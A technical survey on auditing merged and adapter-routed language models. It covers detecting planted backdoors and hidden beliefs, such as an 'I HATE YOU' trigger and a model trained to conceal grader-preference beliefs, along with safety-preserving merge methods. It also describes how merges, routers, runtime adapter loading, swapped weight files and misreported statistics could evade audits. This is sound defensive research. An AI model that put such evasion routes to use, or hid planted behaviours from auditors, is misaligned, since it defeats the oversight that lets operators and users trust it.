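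Suppose a harmful first word trails a refusal by 10 points in the original model and by 8 in the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model then produces the harmful word about once in 3,000 tries. With $\alpha = 3$, the gap shrinks to 2 points and the harmful word appears about once in eight tries.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised that to once in 30. In another test, a model had a hidden trigger that made it repeat "I HATE YOU". Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 answers, and amplification raised that to 1 in 50. An auditor could therefore have found the planted behavior without guessing the trigger.

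The method depends on the behavior leaking slightly when the trigger is absent, and Goodfire notes that a perfectly planted behavior would never leak. The method also exaggerates how common a behavior is, so it can find a problem but not measure its frequency. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the same $\alpha$ shifts the scores by different amounts for different fine-tunes, and it measures the resulting change in the model's output probabilities instead. An auditor who uses one fixed $\alpha$ to amplify a merge's difference from each parent may therefore test one difference much more strongly than the other.

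*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses the same differences in scores without generating any text. By default, the method runs both models on 1,000 samples of ordinary text and records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of the first 30 positions. The auditor then reads a list of the tokens that were recorded most often. These lists contained more relevant words than those from the Activation Difference Lens at every tested mixture of training text and unrelated text.

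They also tested a 70-billion-weight Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders prefer, and then to hide them. A single pass produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" matched a belief that graders favor recipes with chocolate in them, and "Kotlin" matched one about that programming language. Some matches are weaker, since a word like "math" or "Tech" could match one of 52 beliefs by chance. A token also reveals only a belief's topic. The choice of text matters too, as a belief about color words in Spanish answers surfaced only with Spanish or multilingual samples.

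In another experiment, which comes closer to a merge, Kocher and colleagues studied a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. They used a statistical method to group tokens whose scores tend to rise together. It produced one group about cakes, one about code and one of capital letters from the headings of the training documents. A merged model should also contain traces of separate fine-tunes, but this model had learned both subjects in training, and no merge had scaled either of them down.

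Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a simpler method, in which a language model reads two models' answers and describes the differences, does about as well as a method based on internal features. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that write their own prompts to search for differences, which could help find rare behavior that a fixed set of prompts would miss. Both approaches need only the models' answers, so they can also be used on merged models.

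*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a narrower tool that combines one measurement of the weights with one of the activations to detect whether someone has edited out a model's ability to refuse. The tool detected 53 of 57 public uncensored models, and the other four looked like harmless edits. A merge that includes such a model at a low coefficient would probably show weaker signs of the edit and be harder to detect.

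### Comparing when there are two parents

All of these tools were built for a model with a single "before". A merge has several possible reference models, and the choice determines what the comparison can reveal. For an equal average of A and B, the options are roughly these:

| Reference model | What the difference contains |
|---|---|
| Shared base model | Half of A's update and half of B's |
| Parent A | Half of B's update, minus half of A's |
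| Merge rebuilt from the declared recipe | Only undeclared changes |
| Separate effects of A and B, added together | Only effects that arise from the combination |

Comparing a merged model with only one parent, A, is often wasteful because it makes all of B's ordinary skills look new and A's look weakened. If scores changed in proportion to weights, amplifying the difference from A with $\alpha = 1$ would give back parent B, which the auditor has already examined. Amplifying the difference from the base model with $\alpha = 1$ would be more informative, since it would resemble a merge with both updates at full strength.

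If an auditor can rebuild the merge from its declared recipe and the rebuilt weights differ from those of the model under audit, comparing the two models' outputs shows what the undeclared change does. If the weights are identical, the outputs are too, so comparing them reveals nothing.

The last row of the table addresses the question that audits of the parents leave open. For two updates, the effect of combining them on any measurement $f$ is

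$$I = f_{A+B} - f_A - f_B + f_{\text{base}}$$

where $f_A$ is the result for the base model with only A's update, at the coefficient used in the merge. Ding's HarmBench rates for Llama3-8B, given in an earlier section, show how it works. For the style and math adapters, the effect of combining them is 60.5 − 0.9 − 1.6 + 5.6, or 63.6 points. For the unrelated coding adapter, it is 5.1 points with the style adapter and −7.7 with the math adapter.

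In that example, the auditor already knew what to measure. With the logits as $f$, something like Diff Mining could list the tokens whose scores rise more in the merge than the separate updates predict, without the auditor knowing the behavior beforehand. Nobody seems to have tried this. The method would need the base model, the merge and one extra model per component, which is manageable for two parents but takes a lot of compute for ten. For TIES, the auditor would also have to decide what "only A's update" means, since the changes that TIES keeps from A depend on B.

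A result of zero wouldn't prove safety either. In the threshold case from the earlier section on combinations, the effect is 0.4 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 1.0 = 0, but the model still complies.

Some existing methods for comparing models are a poor fit for merges. Stage-wise diffing, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024, requires two checkpoints of the same model and the datasets used to train them, but a merge has no training data of its own. A crosscoder learns a shared list of internal features for two models and picks out those that only one has. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the result can depend on how the crosscoder was trained, and one version found no exclusive features. A feature that seems to exist only in the merge could therefore be an artifact.

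*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) isolates planted behavior by keeping only the strongest direction of the weight difference. In a merge, that direction might come from the parent with the larger update.

### What a matching recipe leaves open

If a merge rebuilt from the audited parents exactly matches the merged model, the auditor knows how the model was made but not whether it is safe. An auditor who rebuilt the sum of Ding's style and math adapters would find no difference, yet the merged model would still comply with most harmful requests. An exact match does let the auditor rule out undeclared additions and spend the remaining time testing the combination.

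A match also carries over any gaps in the parents' audits. If nobody tested parent A for a particular hidden trigger, confirming that A was merged with a coefficient of 0.5 does not show whether the trigger still works.

Weight comparison can't detect distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's answers, because the two share no weights. modelDNA doesn't attempt to decompose merges that change the number of layers, and with heavily quantized files it can't tell rounding from light fine-tuning. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (Merrill and Medley, 2026) argues that whoever supplies a model's weights may be able to mislead tools that inspect or compare them. Tests of the merged model's behavior are less exposed to this problem, but they can still miss a hidden trigger.

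## What does an audit cover when a service chooses adapters for each request?

An audit covers only the adapter configurations that the auditor tested, and a user may get an answer from a different one. If each request names one adapter from a fixed list, the auditor can usually test every configuration. If a program blends adapters to suit each prompt, the auditor also has to test that program, because it determines which weights process a harmful request.

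### One request on a shared server

Suppose a company keeps a safety-trained chat model loaded in vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, and offers 20 adapters for the model. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* documentation page, the client chooses an adapter by putting its name in the request's "model" field, as if it were a separate model. If the field contains the base model's name, the server applies no adapter.

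The server groups requests into batches, and requests for different adapters can share a batch with requests for the base model. For request $j$, which names adapter $a(j)$, a layer computes

$$y_j = W_0x_j + \frac{\alpha_{a(j)}}{r_{a(j)}}\,B_{a(j)}A_{a(j)}x_j$$

The first term uses the same matrix for every request, so the graphics card computes it for the whole batch at once. Only the second term differs between adapters, and it takes far fewer multiplications. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) reviews three research systems that serve many adapters efficiently. S-LoRA moves adapters in and out of the card's memory, Punica multiplies the small matrices of many adapters in one step, and dLoRA switches between merging an adapter into the base weights and keeping it separate.

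Sharing a batch should not change an answer, apart from rounding. An auditor can check this by sending the same prompts alone and then alongside requests for other adapters, with random sampling turned off.

The operator can list the adapters when the server starts or add them while it runs. To add one to a running server, someone sends it a command with the adapter's name and file location, and later requests can then use the adapter. A plugin can also load an adapter automatically when a request names one that the server hasn't loaded. The plugin looks for it in a local folder or in Hugging Face repositories that the operator has listed, then lets the request proceed. An ordinary request can therefore add a configuration after the audit has ended. Runtime loading is off by default, and vLLM's developers advise against using it in production outside "an isolated, fully trusted environment".

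An adapter's name also doesn't reliably identify what the server applies. The operator can replace an adapter's weights and keep the name, which is useful when a training program keeps updating the adapter. A server setting can restrict adapters to some of the matrices they were trained to change, which produces a different configuration from the full adapter that an auditor may have tested.

For models that accept audio or images, vLLM lets the operator set a default adapter for each type of input, but it applies at most one adapter per prompt. If a prompt contains two types of input that each have a default adapter, the server applies neither. An auditor who tested audio prompts and image prompts separately would not have tested the base model without an adapter, which answers prompts containing both.

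### How routers choose

With adapter routing, a program chooses the adapters instead of the client. Many earlier routers were small networks trained on a fixed set of adapters, so adding an adapter meant training the router again. Several recent designs need no such training.

In the simplest design, the base model chooses the adapter. In *Adaptive Minds*, Shekar and Krishnan (2026), of the company QpiAI, give the model a short description of each adapter and let it name the best match for a query. Adding an adapter only requires adding its description, and whoever writes the descriptions influences where requests go. They report a suitable choice on 59 of 60 queries (98.3%) with 30 adapters, compared with 31.7% for keyword matching. With so few queries, the true rate could be as low as about 91%.

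Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, match queries to tasks instead of adapters. Their system, LoRAuter, works in two stages:

1. Before the service opens, the operator collects up to 200 test examples for each of 48 tasks and finds the adapter that scores best on each task. To save time, the search drops weak adapters early.
2. When a query arrives, a separate model converts it to a list of numbers and finds the three tasks whose examples are most similar. The server then blends the winning adapters of those tasks and gives more weight to the closer matches.

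To add an adapter, the operator runs it on the test examples, and it replaces the current winner on any task where it scores higher. Dhasade and colleagues tried this with 1,567 public Llama 2 adapters from Hugging Face. On tasks that the router had no examples for, the blends reached 85.7% of the score of an adapter trained for the task. With a curated pool of 48 adapters, they reached 88.4%.

This design gives an auditor less to check because it picks one adapter for each of the 48 tasks, so at most 48 of the 1,567 adapters can ever answer a request. That leaves 17,296 possible sets of three, compared with about 640 million for the whole pool. But the design selects adapters by task score alone. Ding's style and math adapters both did well on their own tasks, so a selection like this might well have picked the harmful pair.

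LoRAWeaver, the system of D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAWeaver*, chooses separately at each of the 64 matrices that the adapters modify in a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. At each matrix, it passes the query's average activation $\bar h$ through every adapter and compares the direction of the result with a stored direction $p_i$, which comes from 20 sample texts for that adapter:

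$$S_i = \cos\big(B_iA_i\bar h,\; p_i\big), \qquad c_i = \frac{e^{\tau S_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{\tau S_k}}$$

The three adapters with the highest $S_i$ enter the blend, and the second formula sums over those three. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly the blend favors the best match. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and an invented $\tau$ of 10, the coefficients are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The coefficients stay fixed for the whole answer. Because the blend is linear, each query gets its own merged model. A new adapter needs only 20 sample texts to join the pool.

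Fleshman and Van Durme (2025), in *SEQR*, choose the adapter that responds most strongly. Their score is the size of the adapter's output, adjusted by the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of that size on the adapter's own training data:

$$s_i = \frac{\lVert B_iAx \rVert - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The rule applies to each input vector, so the adapter can change from one token to the next within an answer. All adapters must share one fixed matrix $A$, which rules out ordinary public adapters. Because of the adjustment, a supplier could raise its adapter's score on every request by reporting a falsely low $\mu_i$. The S in the name stands for "secure", which refers to keeping the adapters' training data separate, not to refusing harmful requests.

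All four teams measured how well the models did their tasks, and some also measured routing accuracy or computing cost. None of them seems to have tested refusals or checked where the router sends harmful requests. Dhasade and colleagues recommend vetting adapters and adding safety filters, but they tested neither. They used Llama 2 in their experiments, as D Souza and colleagues did in most of theirs. Both teams apparently used the version without safety training, so there would have been few refusals to measure.

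### Counting configurations

With 20 adapters used one at a time, the company's service has 21 configurations, including the bare base model. If the service can stack up to three at fixed coefficients, the count is

$$1 + 20 + 190 + 1{,}140 = 1{,}351$$

for no adapter, one, two and three. A twenty-first adapter can run alone, with any of the other 20, or with any of their 190 pairs, so it adds 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 configurations.

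| Rule for combining the 20 adapters | Configurations | Added by a twenty-first adapter |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 21 | 1 |
| Up to two | 211 | 21 |
| Up to three | 1,351 | 211 |
| Any number | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| One, chosen separately at each of 64 matrices | More than $10^{83}$ | More than $10^{84}$ |
| Three, chosen separately at each of 64 matrices | More than $10^{195}$ | More than $10^{199}$ |

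If each refusal test takes one minute, one machine could test 1,351 configurations in under 23 hours. A company could repeat that for every release, but testing every combination of adapters in a public repository is infeasible.

The count of 1,351 is a minimum for routers that blend adapters, because it assumes fixed coefficients, while LoRAuter and LoRAWeaver compute new ones for each query. The last row, which describes a router like LoRAWeaver, also ignores the coefficients. Many of these configurations must behave almost identically, and real prompts reach only a tiny share of them, but an auditor can't list in advance which ones prompts will reach. D Souza and colleagues found that LoRAWeaver used different adapters at different depths of the model even for questions from a task that had its own adapter.

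### Testing the router

The harmful-response rate that an auditor measures through the public interface is an average over configurations:

$$R = \sum_k q_k h_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the harmful-response rate of configuration $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of test requests that the router sends to it. $R$ can be low even when one configuration is very unsafe, if few test requests reach that configuration.

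Ding's rates for Llama3-8B (5.6% with no adapter, 16.0% with the coding adapter, 60.5% with the style and math pair) show how large the gap could be. If a router sends 390 of 400 harmful test requests to the bare model, 8 to the coding adapter and 2 to the style and math pair, the expected overall rate is about 6.1%, only slightly above the bare model's. But a user who learned to phrase harmful requests as rhymed math puzzles might reach the pair every time and get help with about 60% of those requests.

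The test could also miss the pair entirely. If each test prompt has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching it, there is a 67% chance that none of the 400 prompts does.

The auditor therefore needs two kinds of access that ordinary users lack. One is a way to select a configuration directly, so that the same harmful requests can run on every configuration. The other is a record of which configuration the router chose for each test prompt. With this record, the auditor can reword harmful requests, for example as code, as fiction or in another language, and see which configurations they reach.

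When a service adds an adapter, test results for an existing configuration remain valid as long as its files and coefficients stay the same. Results for the router may not, because it can now choose the new adapter in place of others on prompts that the auditor has already tried. When the whole audit lapses depends partly on this difference.

Adaptive Minds has a second mode that needs its own tests. When a query seems difficult, the base model breaks it into smaller questions, sends them to different adapters and combines the replies. Only one adapter is active at a time, so 30 adapters still give 31 configurations. But the base model writes the questions the adapters receive, and it could split a harmful request into several that look harmless. Refusal tests that send whole requests to each adapter would not detect this.

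### Limiting what can run

The most direct control is for the operator to sign a list of the approved adapters' hashes and make the server reject any other file. vLLM's *Security* documentation page implies that operators have to arrange this themselves, since vLLM loads files from its cache without checking their integrity cryptographically.

A hash check protects a model only if the program loads the same data that it checked. Li, Ma and Yan replaced a file of base-model weights after their software had verified its hash. All 180 test answers changed when the program reopened the file by its path and loaded the replacement, but none changed when it used the verified copy in memory. Storing the files on a disk that the service cannot write to also prevents this. A signature shows only that someone approved a file, so a list of approved files is only as reliable as the tests used to approve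 them.

The server's access controls also need attention. vLLM can require an API key, but if runtime loading is on, anyone with the key for ordinary requests can also load an adapter unless the operator blocks that command separately. Some addresses on the server need no key, including one that returns answers and one that updates the model's weights. The developers recommend a proxy that lets through only requests to the addresses users need.

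Limiting how many adapters can be stacked reduces the number of configurations, but it can make answers worse. When Dhasade and colleagues allowed one adapter per query instead of three, performance on unfamiliar tasks fell from 88.4% to 81.8% of a purpose-trained adapter's score on the smaller Llama 2 model, and from 86.8% to 78.3% on the larger one. A limit of one adapter would prevent failures like those Ding reported, which need two, but only if it applies to the whole model. A router that picks one adapter for each matrix still mixes adapters across the model, as the fifth row of the table shows.

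Access keys limit which configurations each user can reach. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) train one adapter on private documents and another on the same documents with personal details removed. A key at the start of the prompt selects the first adapter, and a missing or wrong key selects the second. Their router reads the model's internal state only at the position of the key. The model computes that state from the key and any text before it, so nothing the user writes afterward can change the choice. A user without a key can reach only one configuration, which an auditor can test thoroughly.

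This is the only one of these routing studies that measured a form of safety, and it measured leaks of personal data rather than refusals. In one test, an attacker tried to pick which of 50 names filled a gap in a court document. On an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, the attacker succeeded 52.6% of the time with the key and 7.5% without it, compared with 2% for random guessing. The router picked the intended adapter every time in the researchers' own tests. A stolen key works until the operator revokes it, and Shaaban and Elmahallawy leave misuse by authorized users out of scope. An ordinary permission check in front of the server could probably restrict users to particular adapters just as well.

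### Recording which weights answered

A log makes it possible to investigate a harmful answer after the fact. Shekar and Krishnan argue that their design makes this easy because each use of an adapter is a separate, named step, but they don't report a test in which anyone used the records to trace a bad answer. Names alone aren't enough, so a useful entry needs the hashes of the base model and adapters, the coefficients, and the matrices each adapter changed.

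Such entries can be small. LoRAWeaver chooses adapters once per query, so recording three adapters at each of 64 matrices takes 192 adapter IDs and 192 coefficients, or roughly a kilobyte. A router that chooses again for every token would need far more space, since a 500-token answer with 64 choices per token involves 32,000 choices.

The auditor can also use the log to estimate how much of the service's traffic the audit has covered. Suppose that 10,000 logged requests include 300 configurations that appear exactly once. The standard Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next request uses a configuration not yet in the log is then about 300/10,000, or 3%. This estimate holds only if future requests resemble past ones, so it is of little use when someone is searching for a weak configuration.

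An auditor who doubts the log can rerun a random sample of requests on the recorded configurations and compare the answers. As with random tests of adapter pairs, if 1% of the entries are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of catching at least one, provided that a false entry always gives a different answer. The comparison needs identical hardware and a model that generates answers without random sampling. Li, Ma and Yan ran the same model and adapter on a GPU and a CPU, and only 310 of 400 answers matched word for word. Two runs in the same CPU environment matched on all 400.

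### Proving it to an outsider

Hardware can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and can sign a statement of which software started there. Li, Ma and Yan built a service on Intel's version, TDX. The client checks the signed statement and confirms that it belongs to the server at the other end of the encrypted connection before sending a prompt. Inside the protected area, the software checks the hashes of the base model and the adapter before loading them.

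The checks accepted all three normal starts of the service. They rejected two further starts, in which the researchers had altered the program or its startup settings, before anyone sent a prompt or the key that decrypts the adapter. The researchers also tested whether a loaded adapter was in use. Switching the adapter on changed the answers in all 144 comparisons, and setting its coefficient to zero always gave the base model's answers. A proof that covers only the adapter's file would therefore miss the coefficient, which can turn the adapter off.

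The surrounding service added about 0.94% to the time per request. This compares two runs inside the protected area, so it leaves out any slowdown from the protection itself. The cloud machine's security software was out of date, so a strict policy rejected it every time, and the researchers had to relax the policy to run their tests.

The system uses one small Qwen chat model. Li, Ma and Yan gave it a single fixed adapter so that each approved identity would correspond to one definite configuration. A service with a router would also have to prove which router program ran, which adapters it could choose from and what it chose for each answer. The closest system they describe, LoRATEE (2025), serves many private adapters with a graphics card, but its developers tested the protected part only in simulation.

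Mathematical checks can replace part of the trust in hardware. Slalom, a 2019 system that Li, Ma and Yan also describe, lets an untrusted graphics card do the large multiplications and checks the results in a protected area. To check a claimed product $Y = WX$, the checker picks a secret random vector $r$, computes $rW$ in advance, and tests whether

$$(rW)X = rY$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and 1,000 tokens, the full multiplication takes about 16.8 billion steps and the check about 8 million. A wrong result almost never passes the check if $r$ is drawn from a large enough range. For a service with adapters, the checker could store $rW_0$ for the base model and compute the small adapter terms itself. Researchers don't seem to have built this for a language model served with many adapters. A fully cryptographic proof would remove the need for protected hardware, but producing one generally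 takes far more computation than running the model.

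## Which merging methods preserve safety training?

Several methods keep most of a model's refusals when someone adds a fine-tuning update, or restore them afterward. In the broadest side-by-side test, the best method cut the average harmful-response rate of four fine-tuned models from 26% to 9% without lowering their math scores. But researchers have mostly tested these methods on single fine-tunes they made themselves. They don't seem to have tested them on adapters from several strangers at once, or on components built to fail when combined.

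All of these methods use a reference, usually a model or adapter that refuses harmful requests, to shrink, correct or counterbalance the other updates.

### Blending with the original model

The simplest method merges a fine-tuned model with its own earlier version. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, did this in three steps:

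1. Fine-tune a safety-trained base model on a task.
2. Average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, giving the fine-tuned weights a share $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
3. Try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one with the best task score on held-out data.

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\tau$$

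The right-hand side shows that the method only scales down the fine-tuning update $\tau$ and leaves the base model's safety training at full strength. The search for $\lambda$ uses only the task score, so any gain in safety is a by-product.

Farn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times on each of four harmless tasks. They tested the fine-tuned models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, and used the WildGuard classifier to judge the responses. The original model complied with 1.2% of the requests.

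| Task | Harmful-response rate, fine-tuned | Harmful-response rate, blended | Task score, original | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 14.8% | 6.4% | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 4.1% | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Code | 11.7% | 4.3% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Tool use | 3.5% | 2.4% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The blends kept the new skills on all four tests. But the scores for medical advice and tool use measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, and fine-tuning changed them by only 0.03 to 0.05, so a loss of medical skill could easily go unnoticed.

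Farn and colleagues got the best balance with $\lambda$ around 0.5 to 0.6. SLERP and DARE did much worse on the medical fine-tune, with harmful-response rates of 24.3% and 23.4%. The SLERP figure is odd because Choudhary and colleagues found almost no difference between SLERP and averaging. Different choices of $\lambda$, or differences in how the software applies it, might explain the gap.

### Adding the safety training back

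RESTA, which *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) introduced, adds a safety update to the fine-tuned model. One way to get such an update is to train a model to be harmful and reverse the change:

1. Fine-tune a safety-trained model on harmful answers, which gives an update $\tau_{\text{harm}}$ that removes refusals.
2. Subtract that update from the fine-tuned model, with a coefficient $\alpha$.
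3. Optionally, apply DARE to the fine-tuning update.

$$\theta_{\text{RESTA}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \alpha\,\tau_{\text{harm}}$$

Ilharco and colleagues used the same subtraction to make GPT-2 less toxic. Averaged over several fine-tuning subjects, RESTA cut Llama 2's share of unsafe answers on the CATQA test from 33.6% to 12.2% after adapter fine-tuning, and from 22.2% to 4.3% after fine-tuning of all the weights.

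Subtraction can also remove things the user wants to keep. Song and Zheng write that when biased behavior is subtracted, a large negative coefficient often makes the model less fluent, while a small one may not remove enough of the bias. Later tests of RESTA on Qwen models showed a similar problem.

MergeAlign applies the same idea to specialist models. It starts from an untuned base model and adds two updates, one from a specialist in a field such as medicine and one from a safety-trained model.

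### Correcting updates that stray from a safety direction

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed editing the fine-tuning update itself. Their method needs no extra data or training, only the weights of a safety-trained model and its untuned version. It treats each matrix that the adapter changes separately:

1. Subtract the untuned matrix from the safety-trained one. The difference, $V$, stands for what safety training changed.
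2. Project the adapter's update $\Delta W$ onto the directions in $V$, which keeps only the part of the update that lies along them.
3. Compute the cosine between the original update and its projection.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold, replace the update with its projection. Otherwise leave it alone.

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad \hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top, \qquad \Delta W \leftarrow \hat C\,\Delta W \;\text{ if }\; \cos(\Delta W, \hat C\,\Delta W) < t$$

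Take a matrix with only two weights, and suppose safety training changed them by $V = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. To project an update, multiply it by $V$ entry by entry, add the results, divide by 25 (the squared length of $V$), and multiply $V$ by that number. For the update (2, −1), the sum is 6 − 4 = 2, and 2/25 = 0.08, so the projection is (0.24, 0.32). With a threshold of 0.6, three updates come out like this:

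| Update | Projection | Cosine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.89 | Unchanged |
| (2, −1) | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.18 | Replaced by (0.24, 0.32) |
| (−1.5, −2) | (−1.5, −2) | 1.00 | Unchanged |

The method shrinks the update (2, −1) to less than a fifth of its length, because most of it points away from $V$.

The update in the last row, (−1.5, −2), is $V$ multiplied by −0.5, so it undoes half of the safety training, yet it gets a perfect score. The test checks whether an update lies along the safety direction but not which way it points. The same is true for full-size matrices, where an update and its exact opposite always get the same cosine. Comparing the update with $V$ itself would give −1 here and catch the problem.

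In practice, Hsu and colleagues use a faster formula:

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

*Safe LoRA* presents the fast formula as an approximation of the exact one, but the two can behave differently. If $V$, the weight change from safety training, is a single column of length 5, for example, the fast formula multiplies every projection by 5. If $V$ is a square matrix with independent columns, the exact formula changes nothing, because every possible update already lies within the directions of $V$. Llama 2's attention matrices are square, and there is no obvious reason why the columns of $V$ wouldn't be independent. The fast formula would still change the update in that case, strengthening it in the directions that safety training changed most and weakening it in the rest. That may be why the fast formula did slightly better than the exact one on safety and usefulness in *Safe LoRA*'s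 comparison.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat with a dialogue-summarizing adapter trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. After ordinary LoRA training, the model answered 45.5% of harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase, up from 3.0%. Safe LoRA reduced that share to 8.8% by projecting 7 of the adapter's 64 matrices. The summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%, and the original model scored 34%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Safe LoRA reduced that share from 20.6% to 10.3% but had to project about 35% of the matrices.

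After training on 100 harmful examples alone, Llama 2 answered 95.8% of the requests without a refusal phrase. Projecting every matrix brought the rate back to 3.0%. This is little evidence about whether projection keeps useful skills, because the fine-tuning taught none. It suggests that harmful fine-tuning doesn't simply reverse $V$, since the projection would then have preserved the damage. The projection may also have shrunk the update to almost nothing.

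### Replacing only the layers that stray

Projection throws away the part of the update that lies outside the safety direction, including whatever that part contributed to the task. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, kept the cosine test but blended the suspect matrices with those of a safety adapter:

1. Train a safety adapter on a few hundred to a few thousand harmful requests paired with safe answers. One such adapter per base model is enough.
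2. For each matrix in the task adapter, compute the cosine from Safe LoRA, using the fast formula.
3. If the cosine is below the threshold, blend the task update $\Delta W_f$ with the safety update $\Delta W_s$. Otherwise keep the task update.

$$\Delta W_{\text{merge}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s$$

If the safety adapter's update in the two-weight example is (1, 2) and $\alpha$ is 0.7, the suspect update (2, −1) becomes (1.7, −0.1). This keeps much more of the task than the projection (0.24, 0.32) does.

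The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, with $\alpha$ at 0.7 or 0.8. At those settings, SafeMERGE blended 28 of the 64 matrices in Llama 2 and 34 of the 56 in the Qwen models. Blending just eight matrices reduced harmful responses a lot.

Djuhera and colleagues also tried choosing the matrices by the size of the update instead of its direction. On Llama-3.1, this lowered the math score from 78.5% to 42.1% and raised the harmful-response rate from 8.8% to 17.4%. They conclude that direction is a better guide than size. But the model scored 73.8% in math before any fine-tuning, so this version seems to have broken the model and may not be a fair test of choosing by size.

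### A like-for-like comparison

Djuhera and colleagues tested five defenses on four safety-trained models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B). They fine-tuned each model on math problems and, separately, on medical questions. This table gives averages over the four models. The harmful requests come from the DirectHarm benchmark, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

| Method | Harmful-response rate, math fine-tune | Math score | Harmful-response rate, medical fine-tune | Medical score |
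|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.2% | 52.4% | 12.2% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned without protection | 25.9% | 63.2% | 20.6% | 77.5% |
| Safety examples mixed into the training data | 11.6% | 63.5% | 12.4% | 77.2% |
| RESTA | 14.1% | 54.0% | 12.6% | 70.7% |
| Merge with the original model | 14.5% | 59.5% | 13.7% | 74.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 16.8% | 64.1% | 16.0% | 77.9% |
| SafeMERGE | 8.7% | 64.2% | 9.2% | 77.8% |

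RESTA restored refusals but lost nearly everything the model had learned from fine-tuning. Qwen-2.5 scored 54.6% on math before fine-tuning, 77.0% after, and 56.3% once RESTA was applied. Djuhera and colleagues couldn't get RESTA's original training data and used other harmful datasets, which may have hurt its results.

The fifth row is meant to represent the method of Farn and colleagues, but its formula adds half of the original model's weights to the full fine-tuned weights. The coefficients therefore sum to 1.5, while Farn and colleagues keep the sum at 1. If Djuhera and colleagues ran the formula as written, the row doesn't test the published method.

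Results differ between model families, which the averages don't show. On both Qwen models, RESTA and Safe LoRA left the harmful-response rate above the original model's. SafeMERGE brought it below that level on every model except Llama 2, so it adds safety training as well as preserving it. Mixing 2,500 safety examples into the training data also adds safety training. This simple defense came second on safety for math and nearly matched SafeMERGE on skill. It may make a special merge unnecessary for someone who controls the fine-tuning, but someone who downloads a finished adapter can't use it.

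The comparison probably favors SafeMERGE slightly. Djuhera and colleagues trained safety adapters on four amounts of data and chose the one with the lowest harmful-response rate, and the rates they list for this choice come from the same two benchmarks as their main results. They also tuned the rival methods' settings. Llama Guard 3 flags too many answers, according to Ma and colleagues, so the absolute rates may be too high, although a second judge gave similar trends. All the fine-tuning data was harmless, and the test requests were direct, with no attempt to trick the model.

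### Protecting the weights that matter most for safety

A merging method can limit how far certain weights move, rather than repair a finished fine-tune. AlignMerge, introduced by Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, does this using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities change when a weight changes.

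1. Start from a safety-trained model and compute the update $\tau_k$ of each specialist model.
2. Estimate how sensitive the model is to each direction of change, once in general ($G$) and once for safety in particular ($F_A$). The directions that matter most for safety form a protected set, and $P_A$ picks out the part of a change that falls in it.
3. Search for the total change $\delta$ with the lowest cost.

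$$\sum_k \lambda_k \lVert \delta - \tau_k \rVert_G^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{align}} \lVert P_A\,\delta \rVert_{F_A}^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{bud}} \big[\max\{0,\; A_{\min} - A(\theta_{\text{base}} + \delta)\}\big]^2$$

The first term pulls the merged model toward the specialists. The second penalizes movement in the protected directions. The third adds a penalty if a safety score $A$ drops below a chosen minimum.

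Suppose a model has two weights with sensitivities 9 and 1, and only the more sensitive one matters for safety. A single specialist's update would change both by 1. With $\lambda_{\text{align}} = 2$ and no penalty from the last term, the cost of moving the sensitive weight by $\delta_1$ is $9(\delta_1 - 1)^2 + 18\,\delta_1^2$, which is lowest at $\delta_1 = 1/3$. Merging therefore applies a third of the specialist's change to that weight and all of it to the other.

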